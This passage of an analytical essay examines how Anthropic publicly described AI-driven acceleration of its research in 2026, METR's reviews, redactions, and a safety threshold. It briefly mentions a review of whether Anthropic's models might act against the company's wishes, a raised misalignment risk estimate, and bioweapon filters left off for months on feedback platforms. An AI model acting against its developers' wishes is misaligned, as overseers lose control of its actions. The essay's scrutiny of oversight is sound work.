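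The public wording did not convey how close the speed-up was to 2x. "Not yet by a factor of 2" could describe a speed-up of 1.2x or 1.97x, and a regulator would probably treat the two very differently.

The policy's word "expect" weakens the defence. If one indicator was already at 1.97 in mid-July and rising, it would have been natural to expect a doubling within months. Anthropic relied on expectations of this kind when it told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. If the same wording applied in August, the company should have been asking where its pace was heading as well as whether it had reached 2. Zinner gives a good reason for counting forecasts. By the time benchmark scores show a faster trend, the research behind them is over, and a safety decision that waits for them comes too late.

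METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, while finding it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Both judgements can be true because the threshold is an early warning of how soon much more dangerous models might arrive. Crossing it is little evidence of how much harm present models could do.

The understatement probably put nobody in danger in August, but it deprived the public of some warning. METR's review came out 83 days after the Risk Report. At double the old pace, 83 days brings as much progress as about five and a half months did before.

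The public had some information about the pace during those weeks. Amodei wrote in September that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer. Later that month, according to Mowshowitz, the technical report on Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5x or more. Someone who read both that report and the August one could have correctly placed the figure between 1.5x and 2x, though the private estimate was at the very top of that range.

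### What Anthropic had said before

Anthropic's earlier statements don't all err in the same direction. The table sets out the main ones, together with those of the autumn.

| 2026 | What Anthropic said publicly | The main doubt about it |
|---|---|---|
| February | Very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research | METR found the evidence inadequate |
| April | AI's effect on the pace of progress is well short of a doubling; staff report being about 4x as productive | The 4x figure is probably too high |
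| June | Engineers add eight times as much code as in 2021–2024 | Anthropic itself says this overstates the gain |
| August | Research is faster, but not yet by a factor of 2 | The private version thought more than 2 plausible |
| September | A speed-up of at least 1.5x | Gives only a minimum |
| November | The company has met its threshold | The forecasts behind this are not public |

The April figure of 4x came from Anthropic's staff, and the company wrote that it took the figure seriously and that the figure matched its own experience. Taken literally, it means that AI helped as much as if every employee did everything four times as fast, including meetings and writing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls that very unlikely. Under Greenblatt's formula, a gain of that kind would have more than doubled the pace of progress (4^0.55 ≈ 2.1)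 even without extra computing power. Yet Anthropic wrote in the same month, in its technical report on Claude Mythos Preview, that it was well short of a doubling. The two statements are consistent only if the 4x covers a limited part of the work or if people overestimated their own gains.

In June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, a post on recursive self-improvement. Besides the figure for code, the post included test results, which Tom's Hardware reported. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. In another test, models had to speed up a piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it run roughly three times as fast in May 2025, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast. Tom's Hardware noted that all these figures were self-reported and unaudited, and that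 they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public.

Huge gains on single tasks may add up to only a modest gain overall, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Anthropic gave precise, impressive numbers for the tasks but only an upper or a lower limit for the overall pace, the figure that mattered for its safety policy. The public could therefore learn more about Claude's abilities than about Anthropic's speed. This hardly amounts to deception, since Anthropic itself cautioned readers about the code figure.

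Anthropic responded to pressure from METR over the February report. Besides criticizing the staff survey, METR objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked that AI could substantially speed up research long before fully automating it. This is roughly what happened over the following months. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version, and wrote a second review to cover the changes.

METR also recommended that Anthropic report evidence that would reveal acceleration earlier. Anthropic's August report did contain leading indicators, and METR used one of them to calculate the 1.97x figure behind the criticism of Anthropic's wording.

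The August report also contained admissions that a company trying to hide bad news would have left out. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes the worst of them. For eleven months, the filters meant to stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where about 50,000 outside contractors gave feedback on its answers. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", and disclosed a model that it had no plans to release. These admissions count in favour of the company's general honesty, though it is easier to admit a fault after fixing it than to announce reaching a threshold.

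Anthropic handled that announcement poorly in November. Two days after the determination appeared in an amendment to the share prospectus, Zinner looked for a statement about the threshold in the company's newsroom and on its policy page and found none. Anthropic did promise in the technical report on Mythos 5.2 "to publish more soon on overall trends in acceleration".

### What readers can and cannot check

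Anthropic redacted most of METR's best evidence, but METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended significantly on it. METR used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered, so readers know only roughly what is missing.

By contrast, Anthropic redacted nothing from a review that METR published two weeks earlier, although it had the right to veto the whole review, and METR changed none of its conclusions. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined whether the company's models might cause serious harm by acting against its wishes. Anthropic therefore left criticism of its models' behaviour alone but removed details of how its research works,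 which looks more like protecting secrets than suppressing criticism. The comparison is imperfect because Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal Risk Report and had fewer secrets to reveal.

Readers of the November assessment can follow METR's analysis of the benchmark scores, but not its reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz regrets that Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, though he would accept the redactions if there would have been no assessment without them.

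According to Brinsa, METR itself relied on Anthropic's data and on what employees told it, and it never tried the unreleased models or asked to. Anthropic's employees also disagreed about the causes. One told METR that AI had led people to try many more ideas, because they used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Full publication would therefore not have settled the matter, but other researchers could have weighed the evidence themselves. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

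The missing forecasts matter most for the threshold, because without them outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic recognised it promptly or months late. The company based its November determination partly on what it expected from future models, and METR could not publish the forecasts it had seen for them. Zinner adds that the filing does not identify the models or give the size or timing of the acceleration Anthropic expects.

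### Protecting the field or protecting a lead

Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could speed up other developers. This fits Amodei's appeal well, since a company that wants the field to slow down should not publish instructions for going faster. The redactions also help Anthropic protect its lead, which fits McCandlish's other reason, that the details were commercially sensitive.

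Secrecy has a drawback even on Amodei's own theory. His November essay lists "detailed analyses of risks" among the things that a responsible company shares, because they help society oversee AI. Publishing an analysis of bottlenecks would show a rival where to spend its money, but it would also help a government decide whether to limit computing power or the use of AI in research.

Publishing a forecast of the next model's capabilities would give rivals less technical help, because it would reveal less about how to build the model, though it might frighten them into moving faster. Anthropic may also have had a legal reason to withhold forecasts, because it was about to sell shares and securities law discourages a company from promoting its future products at such a time.

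Neither reason explains the wording of the August report very well. The sentence about plausibly exceeding a factor of 2 contains no method a rival could copy, and Anthropic let METR publish it in November. News of a doubling might have encouraged other companies to automate their research, but Anthropic had already advertised the benefits of doing so in June. The redactions from METR's assessment are therefore easier to defend than the omission from the company's own report.

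The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz agrees that lawmakers should ask for METR's full report and whatever else the company knows. If Congress kept the material confidential, officials could see the evidence without competitors seeing it, and both of Anthropic's reasons for the redactions would be much weaker.
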